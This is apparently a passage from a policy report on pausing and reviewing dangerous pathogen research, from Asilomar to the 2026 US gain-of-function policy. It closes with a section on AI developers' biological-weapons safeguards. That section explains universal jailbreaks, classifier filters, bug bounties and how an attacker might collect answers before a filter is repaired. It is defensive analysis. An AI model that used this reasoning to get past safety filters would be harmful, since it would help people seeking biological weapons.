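Watson was probably right about the size of the danger, but nobody could have shown this in 1974. The pause was short and narrow, and it led to a safeguard that let scientists resume most of the work while the probability of harm was still unknown. Its main weakness was that the Asilomar participants focused on accidents and said little about deliberate misuse. Most of them also wanted to do the experiments, so they had a reason to find some level of containment acceptable.

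Later versions of the 1976 guidelines were still in force in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement. The new policy would cover all biohazards, whether or not they involve recombinant DNA, and would loosen the rules for low-risk work.

### Bird flu in ferrets, 2011 to 2013

In 2011, Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers describing H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ferrets catch and transmit flu much as people do, but experiments on them could not show whether the altered viruses would spread among people or how many they would kill. Researchers could not ethically test this on people.

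The viruses already existed, so the most urgent decision was what to publish. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use research, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but withhold the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 it reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

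The board had new information about the danger. Fouchier had explained, for example, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to what many readers had assumed. It had also become clear that officials had no practical way to share the full details with only the health workers who needed them. That would have mattered even if the viruses had been as deadly as people first feared, because a safeguard that probably won't work is hard to justify however serious the threat.

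On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They stopped experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and work with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. They continued to test H5N1 viruses found in nature, because a natural virus might gain the ability to spread between mammals during the pause.

The 60-day pause turned into what The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* calls a year-long moratorium. The researchers had wanted to give governments time to discuss the work, and governments needed much longer than two months. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, but only for countries that had settled their rules. Laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories abroad, had to wait for the US government's funding criteria, which appeared the following month.

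The year produced better biosafety guidance and rules for deciding which studies to fund, but little evidence about whether the altered viruses would spread among people. The researchers decided the scope of the pause and when it ended, which is a clear conflict of interest. Yet they accepted about ten more months of delay than they had promised. The delay was easier to accept because few laboratories in the world could do these experiments and most of their leaders had signed, so those who paused had little reason to worry that a rival would publish first.

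### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Three accidents at US government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. Workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a dangerous bird flu virus had contaminated a sample of a milder one, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of them involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to trust good laboratories to avoid basic mistakes.

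On 17 October, the White House stopped new federal funding for research that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. MERS is a coronavirus disease that had emerged in the Middle East two years earlier. The government also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The Scientist reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, said such studies helped scientists judge which viruses might cause a pandemic. The government could accept this and still pause the research, because useful research can still carry an unacceptable risk.

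The pause did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH stopped 21 projects and eventually let 10 of them continue.

Vaccine researchers had complained most about the pause on MERS projects. Ordinary mice do not become ill with MERS, so scientists who wanted to test a vaccine in mice tried to adapt the virus to them. Adapting the virus this way makes it more harmful to a mammal, so the work fell under the wording of the pause, although the adapted virus may well become less able to infect people. Flu researchers similarly feared that the pause would delay the laboratory work they use to interpret surveillance samples and to make vaccine strains grow well.

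NIH exempted the first MERS projects within about two months, which limited the damage. But if nearly half of the stopped projects turned out to be needed urgently, the original description was too broad. It should have excluded adaptation to laboratory animals from the start, unless there was reason to expect a greater danger to people.

NIH also had to decide whether the pause covered borderline projects. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes one such decision from 2016, based on emails the campaign group obtained. The non-profit EcoHealth Alliance reported that its Chinese collaborators had combined parts of different SARS-like bat viruses, and it proposed to test how well the new viruses infected cells and animals. It also wanted to build similar viruses from MERS. NIH managers referred the plan to an internal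 committee, which allowed it.

As a condition of the permission, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH if one of the new viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. This rule was much clearer than "reasonably anticipated", since two scientists looking at the same growth curves would probably agree on whether to stop. But NIH depended on the researchers to report their own results. In 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one of the viruses had become sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this.

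During the pause, the government commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon, and the biosecurity board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Gryphon and the board had both finished by May 2016. The pause continued until December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing individual projects, so for roughly half of its 38 months scientists were waiting for officials to agree on rules rather than for evidence about the risk.

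### The suspension of 2025

By 2025, many politicians believed that risky laboratory work might have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order called for an immediate end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and for a suspension of such research in the United States at least until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy but took 441.

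No single experiment or accident prompted the suspension, so officials had to work out which of thousands of projects fitted the order's definition. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) explains how the agency did this. The definition resembled the one in the 2026 policy, but it covered only projects that sought or achieved a listed outcome and did not mention a "substantial risk" of one. On 18 June, NIH gave researchers 12 days to check their own work for projects the agency had missed. It would not accept requests for exceptions, whereas in 2014 an agency head could grant them.

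NIH's leaders and scientific staff disagreed about what to do with doubtful cases. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that could fall under the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that all the projects would be paused until the new policy provided a final decision.

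Memoli in effect treated every project that could not be ruled out as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI later did the same with Astra, but its assessors still had doubts about that model, whereas Memoli also stopped projects that the responsible experts had examined and cleared. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has argued that funding agencies should not judge their own work. That is a good reason to want an independent reviewer, but a weaker one for setting aside the staff's judgement for more than a year while no such reviewer exists.

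Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis (TB) and HIV, counted more than 40 awards on the suspended list in July 2025, at least 22 of them concerning TB. Citing press reports, the group adds that Memoli had overruled staff on nearly a dozen TB studies and had told the White House about another 172 awards that NIH might suspend.

Twelve of the TB awards were on the list because NIH thought they might make the bacterium resistant to useful treatments. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let TB bacteria resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. A scientist can identify such a gene by growing bacteria with a drug and seeing which ones survive. On a literal reading, this experiment "achieves" resistance, even if hospital patients already have infections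 with the same mutation.

The 1976 guidelines handled this problem better. They barred researchers from adding drug resistance to a microbe if it could interfere with treatment, unless the microbe was known to acquire that resistance naturally. A similar exception in 2025 would probably have spared many of the TB projects without allowing anyone to create a new kind of resistance.

Critics of the suspension also point out that TB is unlikely to cause a sudden epidemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. The first reason is convincing, but the second is less so because some of these experiments involve strains that antibiotics no longer kill. A worker infected with a strain resistant to several drugs could be in serious danger, which is a reason for strict containment but not obviously for a halt.

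The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH, on behalf of 40 organizations, that the orders had halted TB methods that laboratories had used safely for more than 40 years. It warned that the suspensions could drive researchers out of the field. If that happens, some of the harm will outlast the suspensions, because a laboratory that has lost its trained staff can't simply resume where it stopped. Both ASM and Treatment Action Group represent people who depend on this research, so their estimates of the harm may be too high. But NIH did not publish an assessment of each project's risks, so there is little evidence to weigh against those estimates.

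In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that, despite the new policy, the suspended projects would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, reported that 40 were still paused, about half of them on TB. Scientists were puzzled that some of the others had been paused, because those projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. NIH had also paused at least a few more studies since 2025.

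The suspension has an exit condition. The US government keeps it in force until agencies have issued guidance for carrying out the new policy and have set up the independent review body. The policy's timetable is confusing, however:

| Step | Deadline, counted from the policy's date of 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agencies set up the independent review body | 18 October 2026 |
| Funding agencies issue guidance to universities and other institutions | 17 November 2026 |
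| Departments issue their own implementation guidance | 16 January 2027 |
| Institutions set up review committees and procedures | 16 January 2027 |

Huxiu gives 26 October as the date for the review body, apparently counting from the day the policy became public. In its news report *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, expected the policy to take effect in mid-November. But the policy mentions both 120 and 180 days for guidance and does not specify which guidance must be ready before the suspension ends.

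Even on the earlier date, most of the paused projects could not restart in 2026. A project that might be dangerous must still go through the independent review, which should take up to 90 days once the reviewers have the documents. If the review takes that long, a laboratory that submitted everything in mid-November would get an answer in mid-February 2027, some 20 months after NIH began the suspensions. If NIH decides that a project is not potential DGOF, the laboratory could resume sooner, but it would have lost more than a year unnecessarily.

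### How much danger a pause removes

A three-year pause removes three years of accident risk if a laboratory would otherwise work with a dangerous virus indefinitely. But a laboratory with a fixed set of experiments to finish may do them three years later at the same risk. In that case, the pause prevents an accident only if the work becomes safer or never takes place.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates give a rough upper limit on the benefit of the 2014 pause. Eleven projects remained stopped. If stopping each one kept one laboratory from dangerous work for all 38 months, the pause removed about 35 laboratory-years of such work. At a risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, the pause would have had about a 0.35% to 3.5% chance of preventing a pandemic. Even the lower figure would justify stopping eleven projects, because a pandemic can kill millions of people. Under Fouchier's estimate,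 the chance would be about one in a billion, and almost any loss of research would outweigh the benefit. The true chance was probably well below 3.5%, since not all eleven projects involved viruses as dangerous as those Lipsitch and Inglesby considered.

The balance looks quite different for the TB suspension. TB kills about 1.3 million people a year. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the stopped research has a one in ten chance of leading to a treatment that cuts these deaths by 1%, and that the suspension delays this treatment by a year. The expected loss is then 1,300 lives. TB spreads slowly and already infects millions of people, so escapes from some twenty laboratories could hardly cause that many additional deaths unless the work produced something much worse than the strains already in circulation.

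The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the 2026 policy, doubts that such pauses delay treatments at all. In *Headwinds and harm*, he challenges defenders of the research to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function work helped to produce a test, drug or vaccine. He accuses them of defending dangerous work by citing the benefits of ordinary gain-of-function research, which he does not oppose. This is a fair criticism of some arguments for the ferret experiments, but it does little to defend the 2025 suspension, because critics of that suspension mainly object that it stopped ordinary research too.

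The downside of a pause also depends on whether scientists can answer the same question more safely. Gillum and colleagues describe a long dispute about this. Some researchers think less hazardous substitute viruses could provide many of the same benefits, while others reply that substitutes often behave differently in the ways that matter, such as how well they infect cells or survive outside the body. Each side can be right about some experiments. A funder who required each applicant to explain why a safer method would not work could stop only the experiments that have a good substitute.

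Government pauses may also move risky work elsewhere. Participants in Gillum and colleagues' workshop feared that rules limited to federal funding would encourage researchers to move their work to less regulated places. The 2014 and 2025 pauses were both limited in this way, but the voluntary pause on H5N1 research covered the people who could do the work, whoever funded them.

### Mirror organisms

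Scientists asked for a halt to work on mirror organisms before anyone could do the dangerous experiment of making one. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and every known organism builds its proteins and DNA from the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but nobody has come close to making a living mirror cell.

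In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had hoped to build such bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect mirror bacteria either. The scientists thought the technology was probably at least ten years away. They asked that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts to create one.

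The mirror proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as the Wingspread Declaration would. The 1974 letter asked scientists to defer experiments only until they could assess the risks better, and people expected an answer within about a year. The mirror proposal sets no end date, so the pause could last indefinitely. Researchers can safely study parts of the question, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but the most direct test would be to make the organism, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

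An indefinite halt would be hard to defend for TB research, but it is much easier to defend for mirror bacteria because no patient depends on them and no laboratory has to close. The scientists also exempted mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The halt easily passes Steel's consistency test, even though it has no end date.

Huxiu reports that some scientists consider a ban on mirror life premature and that no government has yet passed one. The National Academies are reviewing the question, according to Gillum and colleagues. Deciding what to ban is difficult because a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery would be useful for producing drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

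A footnote to the US government's July 2026 policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as an outcome of dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, calls this "excellent". Because the policy covers research that "seeks" such an outcome, it would presumably bar federal money for protein-making machinery intended for a mirror cell but not for the same machinery intended for a drug. A privately funded laboratory could build either. The government has told an interagency group to explore rules for privately funded research, but it acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work would require new legislation.

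## Reviewing pathogen research and allowing it under conditions

A funder can review doubtful projects one by one instead of halting a whole field, and allow the ones that seem safe enough, usually with conditions on how the scientists work. This could have avoided much of the harm that the 2025 suspension did to TB research, because a harmless project would have had to wait only for its own review, not for a new national policy. But the approach protects the public only if dangerous projects reach the reviewers.

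### The 2017 framework and its few referrals

In December 2017, a health department framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" replaced the US funding pause. These are pathogens made more transmissible or more virulent that could probably spread widely and make many people seriously ill. If a funding agency reasonably anticipated that proposed research would create, transfer or use one, it had to refer the proposal to a department-level panel. The panel considered, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. It then advised the agency, which decided whether to fund the research.

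According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel only ever reviewed a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Agencies may have referred only their strongest proposals, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviews were weak. The small number of reviews is more worrying, though it could mean either that very few projects met the definition or that agencies failed to refer those that did. To find out, someone would have had to check a sample of the unreferred projects, and the framework didn't provide for this.

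Reason argues that agencies missed projects, and gives the coronavirus experiments in Wuhan as an example. NIH told Congress in 2021 that those experiments fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the bat viruses involved could infect people. If NIH had no good test for this, it was treating a lack of evidence as if it ruled out the danger.

The 2024 policy would have sent more studies to special review (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024), but the government withdrew it before anyone could see whether agencies would refer more projects.

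### From the scientist's signature to the funder's decision

The July 2026 policy requires a project's leader to make the first check before applying for federal money, by determining whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and confirming the answer in writing. An official appointed by the university for this purpose then certifies that the application is accurate. Universities with federal funding must also look for such research among projects that others pay for, and report it to their main federal funder once a year. The policy does not stop privately funded projects, but it makes the government aware of them.

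The hypothetical project to make the 2003 SARS virus grow better in culture had an estimated 5% chance of producing a more transmissible virus. The scientist would have to take it to her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The government encourages universities to include local residents and members of their biosafety committee on it. Before applying, the scientist and the review committee would write an initial analysis of the project's risks and benefits.

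The funding agency then checks her attestation and can classify the project as potential DGOF even if she did not. If the agency is seriously considering the project, she and the committee must add a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Requiring these only at this stage is sensible because most grant applications fail and never need them.

All federal agencies send these documents to a single independent third-party review body. Its members should include experts in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can give it information that a university committee would not see. A single body is also more likely than dozens of separate committees to treat similar projects alike. It should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", so the deadline is not binding.

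"Independent third-party" suggests more independence than the policy guarantees. The funding agencies set up the body, officials can sit on it, and the policy does not specify who chooses the members. Members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but an official may still feel pressure to agree with the head of her agency. The policy does improve on the 2017 framework, though, because reviewers also receive attestations that scientists made about projects they considered safe.

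The review body advises the funding agency, which makes the decision. The agency must not fund a project that meets the DGOF definition, but the policy doesn't explicitly prevent it from ignoring a negative recommendation made for another reason. The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the reviewers can't tell whether a project is DGOF. Since the review is meant to "ensure" that the research does not meet the definition, the most natural reading is that an unresolved case gets no funding. That reading puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as Anthropic's 2025 policy put it on the company.

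A faster review, to be completed within 30 days, is available if the research is critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared public health or agricultural emergency. The head of a funding agency can request it after consulting two White House officials, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. The agency therefore has to weigh the benefits against the risks, at least provisionally, before it can ask for the review. A successful request only speeds up the review. Unlike the 2014 pause, the 2026 ban on DGOF research has no waiver for urgent projects.

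### A plan to avoid the outcome

The risk mitigation plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research takes place. For the SARS project, a suitable plan might use a weakened version of the virus that cannot spread between people, and a rule for stopping if the virus starts to behave unexpectedly. Moving the original experiment to the most secure laboratory in the country would not be enough, because the scientists might still produce a more transmissible virus.

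This differs from the approach at Asilomar, where biologists mostly asked how much containment would make an experiment acceptable. It also gives little weight to Fouchier's argument that many layers of protection made a pandemic from his ferret experiments almost impossible. Even if he was right about his own laboratory, other people could repeat the experiment in less safe ones once he had published it.

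However, the policy's definition of the plan excludes any plan for carrying out "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this means the changes must make the SARS project so safe that it is no longer even potential DGOF. But elsewhere the policy allows agencies to fund potential DGOF research after review and describes how universities should supervise it. A reviewer who followed the definition might require the scientist to reduce the 5% chance until it was negligible, while one who followed the rest of the policy could accept any chance that was not "substantial". The second reading is more plausible, because under the first there would be no funded potential DGOF research to supervise.

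### The conditions on funded work

Once a project has funding, the scientist must follow the approved plan, and the funding agency must approve any changes to it. The university's committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan and that the safeguards still suit the work.

The policy's listed safeguards are mostly about security. They include strong cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory or handle its materials, controls on the transfer of technology and intellectual property, and notice to journals before scientists submit a paper. The 1976 guidelines, by contrast, were mainly about preventing accidents. The 2026 list does not include physical containment, although the list is not exhaustive and the review body must include biosafety experts.

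Containment still matters because a project with an acceptable level of risk can still go wrong. Separate rules cover containment, including the federal regulations for officially listed, especially dangerous agents and the NIH guidelines for genetically modified organisms. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing those guidelines with rules that would apply at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. NIH accepted comments until 19 October, and the new rules would take effect six months after it publishes a final version. Until then, scientists must follow both the new security conditions and containment rules that NIH considers out of date.

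Notifying journals early addresses a problem from the 2011 bird flu dispute, when the government's advisers had to decide what to do about two papers that scientists had already submitted. It gives editors time to arrange a security review. But the policy only suggests that journals "consider" stricter review for potential DGOF research, and a scientist whose paper one journal rejects can try another. It is better to settle what she may publish in the approved plan, because she agrees to it before she has any results.

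### Work done only on a computer

The policy exempts most purely computational work, including the development of models and software. A scientist can therefore design a new virus on a computer without this review, even if making the virus in a laboratory would be DGOF research.

The exemption makes practical sense because a design can't escape from a laboratory and infect anyone, and researchers use the same software to develop vaccines and drugs. If every computational project with a conceivable misuse needed approval, the review body would have little time left to review experiments with live pathogens.

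The policy's weakness is that a design can still be an information hazard. A scientist could publish a harmful design without review under it, and someone else could then try to make it. For now, the White House science office will convene agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

Another check comes when someone orders the DNA. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, includes NIH guidance from 13 November 2026 on a national policy for screening such orders. By 13 July 2027, federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow the policy. By 11 October 2027, the same will apply to equipment for making DNA and RNA in their own laboratories. This should make it harder to turn a known dangerous sequence into a real organism. It may work less well for a new design, which might not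 resemble anything the supplier knows to be dangerous. A buyer without federal funding can also look for a less careful supplier.

### When doubt arises during a project

Experiments produce surprises, so the approval of a plan cannot be the last decision. The policy requires scientists to keep checking their work and to halt it in three situations:

| What the scientist notices | What she must do |
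|---|---|
| A project that the independent body has not reviewed may be potential DGOF research | Halt, prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's committee, and inform the funding agency |
| A project that the body has reviewed now carries a greater risk | Halt and notify the committee, the university's designated official and the funding agency, to find out whether the plan must change or the project needs another review |
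| Any project may meet the definition of DGOF research | Halt immediately and notify the same three parties within 24 hours |

A short halt disrupts the work so little that mere suspicion justifies it, and it means the scientist does not have to settle a difficult question alone while the experiment is still running.

But the halt may last a long time, because the policy sets no deadline for deciding whether a halted project is DGOF and does not specify who can let the scientist resume. If the project needs a full independent review, she could wait three months or more, by which time her cells and animals may be useless. The policy also gives no instructions for handling the organism. If she has accidentally made a more transmissible virus, it will still be in her freezer after the experiment is halted, and somebody will have to decide whether to destroy, secure or study it.

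The penalty for not reporting DGOF research can include five years without federal life sciences funding. It also applies when a scientist fails to recognize that her work is DGOF, so even an honest mistake could end her career. Whether the penalty makes a scientist report her work depends partly on how likely she is to get caught. Suppose she would lose three months of work to a halt and 60 months to the penalty. If all unreported DGOF research were discovered, it would be in her own interest to report whenever she saw more than a 5% chance that her work was DGOF. If only a quarter of it were discovered, that threshold would rise to 20%.

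Outsiders may have trouble detecting such cases. The university committee's yearly check covers only projects that the independent body has already reviewed, so if an ordinary project produces something unexpected, often only the people in the laboratory will know. They may have a financial reason to report it. The policy requires grant recipients to confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that law, someone who knowingly obtains federal money through false statements can be made to pay three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who brings a successful case receives a share of the money recovered. A scientist who hid a result might be liable, though one who made an honest mistake should not be.

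### Checking the projects that nobody flagged

Each year, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations, which are scientists' written statements that their projects are not DGOF or potential DGOF. These audits could supply the evidence that was missing under the 2017 framework, because they cover projects that nobody thought needed review.

Suppose scientists make 10,000 negative attestations a year. If the body audits 2,500 and finds five that are wrong, it can estimate that about 20 of the 10,000 are wrong. If it audits only 100 and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 300 missed projects. But auditing 2,500 would mean about ten every working day, in addition to the body's ordinary reviews. And because the policy sets a maximum but no minimum, the body could audit none.

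Random selection is fair and lets the body estimate the overall error rate, but it is an inefficient way to find the most dangerous mistakes. An attestation about a flu virus deserves more attention than one about a harmless yeast. The body could review both a random sample and a targeted one, although the policy mentions only random selection. Funding agencies must review every attestation for the projects they are considering, so they are better placed to look for the obvious cases.

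### The fear of a chilling effect

Scientists may respond to a strict policy by avoiding a whole topic, including the harmless work within it. Reviewers don't see this effect because scientists never submit the proposals. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who chooses a safer subject avoids the analysis, the wait and the risk of a penalty. Her university has even more reason to be cautious, because the government may treat one employee's violation as the institution's own and suspend its eligibility for life sciences funding. A university lawyer might discourage a project that the independent body would have approved.

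ASM (2026) objects that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would not stop someone from misusing a published method. Brenna Doran, a consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), doubts that another oversight committee fills any specific gap. But the 2017 framework led to only a handful of reviews, which suggests that there was a gap. She also asks who will choose the committee's members, which the policy does not specify.

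Marc Lipsitch has argued for tighter controls for more than a decade, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he thinks the ways the government could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". If even a supporter of regulation cannot predict which experiments the policy will stop, a cautious scientist has good reason to avoid any that it might.

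The US government's main argument is that some research carries great risks without matching benefits, so nobody should do it. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya adds that everyone in biomedical research must monitor risks and be accountable for reporting them, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The government also says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single, clear one, and denies that it intends to impede basic or applied research.

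A single procedure helps universities that used to follow several, but the standard is not yet clear because the policy doesn't define "substantial risk". In the policy's introduction, the government also promises not to prohibit the development of essential medical products, but the definition of DGOF research contains no exception for them. A vaccine researcher who wants to adapt a virus to mice, as MERS researchers did in 2014, can't tell whether the promise or the definition would apply. The critics are probably right that some scientists will avoid useful work until agencies answer such questions. Guidance with worked examples of permitted experiments would reassure them more than a general promise.

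### The deadlines of October and November 2026

It is unclear whether agencies set up the independent review body by 18 October 2026. NIH, the largest funder of this research, was due to issue guidance to universities by 17 November and probably missed that date. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list included NIH notices dated as recently as 16 November, but none that put this policy into practice, and it still described the paused projects as waiting for NIH's requirements. The list could have missed a new notice. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) counts the 120 days from the policy's public release, not its date of issue, which would make the guidance due on 25 November.

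The delay matters because universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and procedures. Guidance issued on 17 November would have given them 60 days to apply it, and each week of delay shortens that time. Butler Snow's *new federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, a law firm's briefing, recommends that they start preparing without it. They can appoint a committee and train staff, but they can't yet tell the committee which review standards to use. A university also can't submit a potential DGOF proposal to a federal agency until its procedures are in place, so late guidance may delay new projects as well as those NIH has already paused.

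## Safeguards for AI models that might help make biological weapons

AI developers can't review their users' projects in advance the way a funding agency can review a pathogen project, which has a written plan and a named leader. Millions of people use a model for purposes they never explain, and the few who want a weapon will lie about it. Developers therefore build most of their safeguards into the service. They screen questions and answers, look for misuse afterwards, and try to stop anyone from stealing the model and running it elsewhere.

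### Three decisions in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used these protections. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks related to weapons, and the result of its uplift trial was too close to the company's limit. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but it did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It left open the option of returning to its basic safeguards.

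The test results were only part of the reason. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet shown they were necessary. It wanted them ready early and expected to improve them through use. This is a good argument for precaution, because a company that waits for confirmation has to debug its filters while people are using the dangerous model.

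Anthropic did claim to have ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objects that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, including early-warning tests for it, by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force in May 2025 contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic could measure Opus 4 against a threshold for helping state weapons programs, which it had added in March 2025. But without tests published in advance, outsiders could not easily judge how far below that threshold the model was.

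OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the threshold for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system met that threshold.

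Two weeks later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems, had reached the company's alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The company said the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages to meet that threshold. It did not claim that the model had reached the critical capability level.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model with a worrying amount of relevant knowledge, but no proof that it could help a novice through every step of making a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI acted as if their models had crossed the threshold, while Google DeepMind described an early warning. This difference may lie mostly in how the companies write their thresholds, so it does not necessarily mean that the Gemini model was safer. A later trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from around that time,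 could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, so the companies' uncertainty was reasonable.

### Why one jailbreak matters more than many small leaks

Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts about how a model might contribute to an attack. The experts stressed that making a biological weapon takes a long time, often fails, and would require repeated help. Anthropic therefore concentrates on preventing universal jailbreaks, which would let an attacker get reliable answers throughout the project. It does not try to block every isolated fact that anyone can find in a library.

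Suppose an attacker needs 20 correct answers, and a trick has a 90% chance of getting each one past the safeguards. If the chances are independent and he asks each question once, he receives all 20 only about 12% of the time. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question, so his chance is close to 100%. He can repeat a refused question, but each repetition gives the company another chance to notice him.

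The main barrier is a set of classifiers, which are AI models that check the user's messages and the main model's replies, blocking dangerous ones as they appear. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into three categories: prohibited, possibly acceptable but relevant to weapons, and clearly acceptable. A language model then generated example conversations of each kind, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on these. At first they covered only biological weapons. OpenAI used a related design for ChatGPT agent, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model checked whether the content was dangerous.

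Real-time filters have to be fast and use little compute, so Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers on stored conversations afterwards. These can't stop an answer the user has already read, but they can find a jailbreak that the faster filters missed. They also require the company to keep conversations for a while. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model when it appeared in June 2026. Some hospitals and companies may find the retention requirement a greater burden than an occasional refusal.

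In Anthropic's bug bounty, invited participants look for universal jailbreaks by trying to get answers to a set of test questions related to the weapons Anthropic is concerned about. OpenAI opened a similar program for ChatGPT agent and offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4, its bounty and other tests had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks.

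When somebody finds a way past the filters, Anthropic aims to repair them within days to weeks. A language model writes many variations of the attack, and the company trains a classifier to recognize them. In Anthropic's research, this greatly reduced the success of similar attacks and helped somewhat less against different ones. A week's delay matters less if an attacker needs advice for months. An attacker who expects the repair could collect as many answers as possible beforehand, but could not yet ask about problems that come up later in the laboratory.

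### Finding the person behind the questions

A company can also suspend the account of someone who keeps trying to get past its safeguards. If each attempt carried only a 2% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 98% chance of losing his account. He could spread the attempts over many accounts, so suspensions work best when the company can recognize that the same person is behind them.

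Banning people over one blocked question would be a mistake. Suppose one question in a million comes from a would-be attacker, the filter catches 95% of these, and it blocks 0.05% of all questions. In every million questions, it would block about 500, of which only about one would be malicious. A reviewer needs more evidence, such as a pattern of related requests or signs that the user is hiding their identity.

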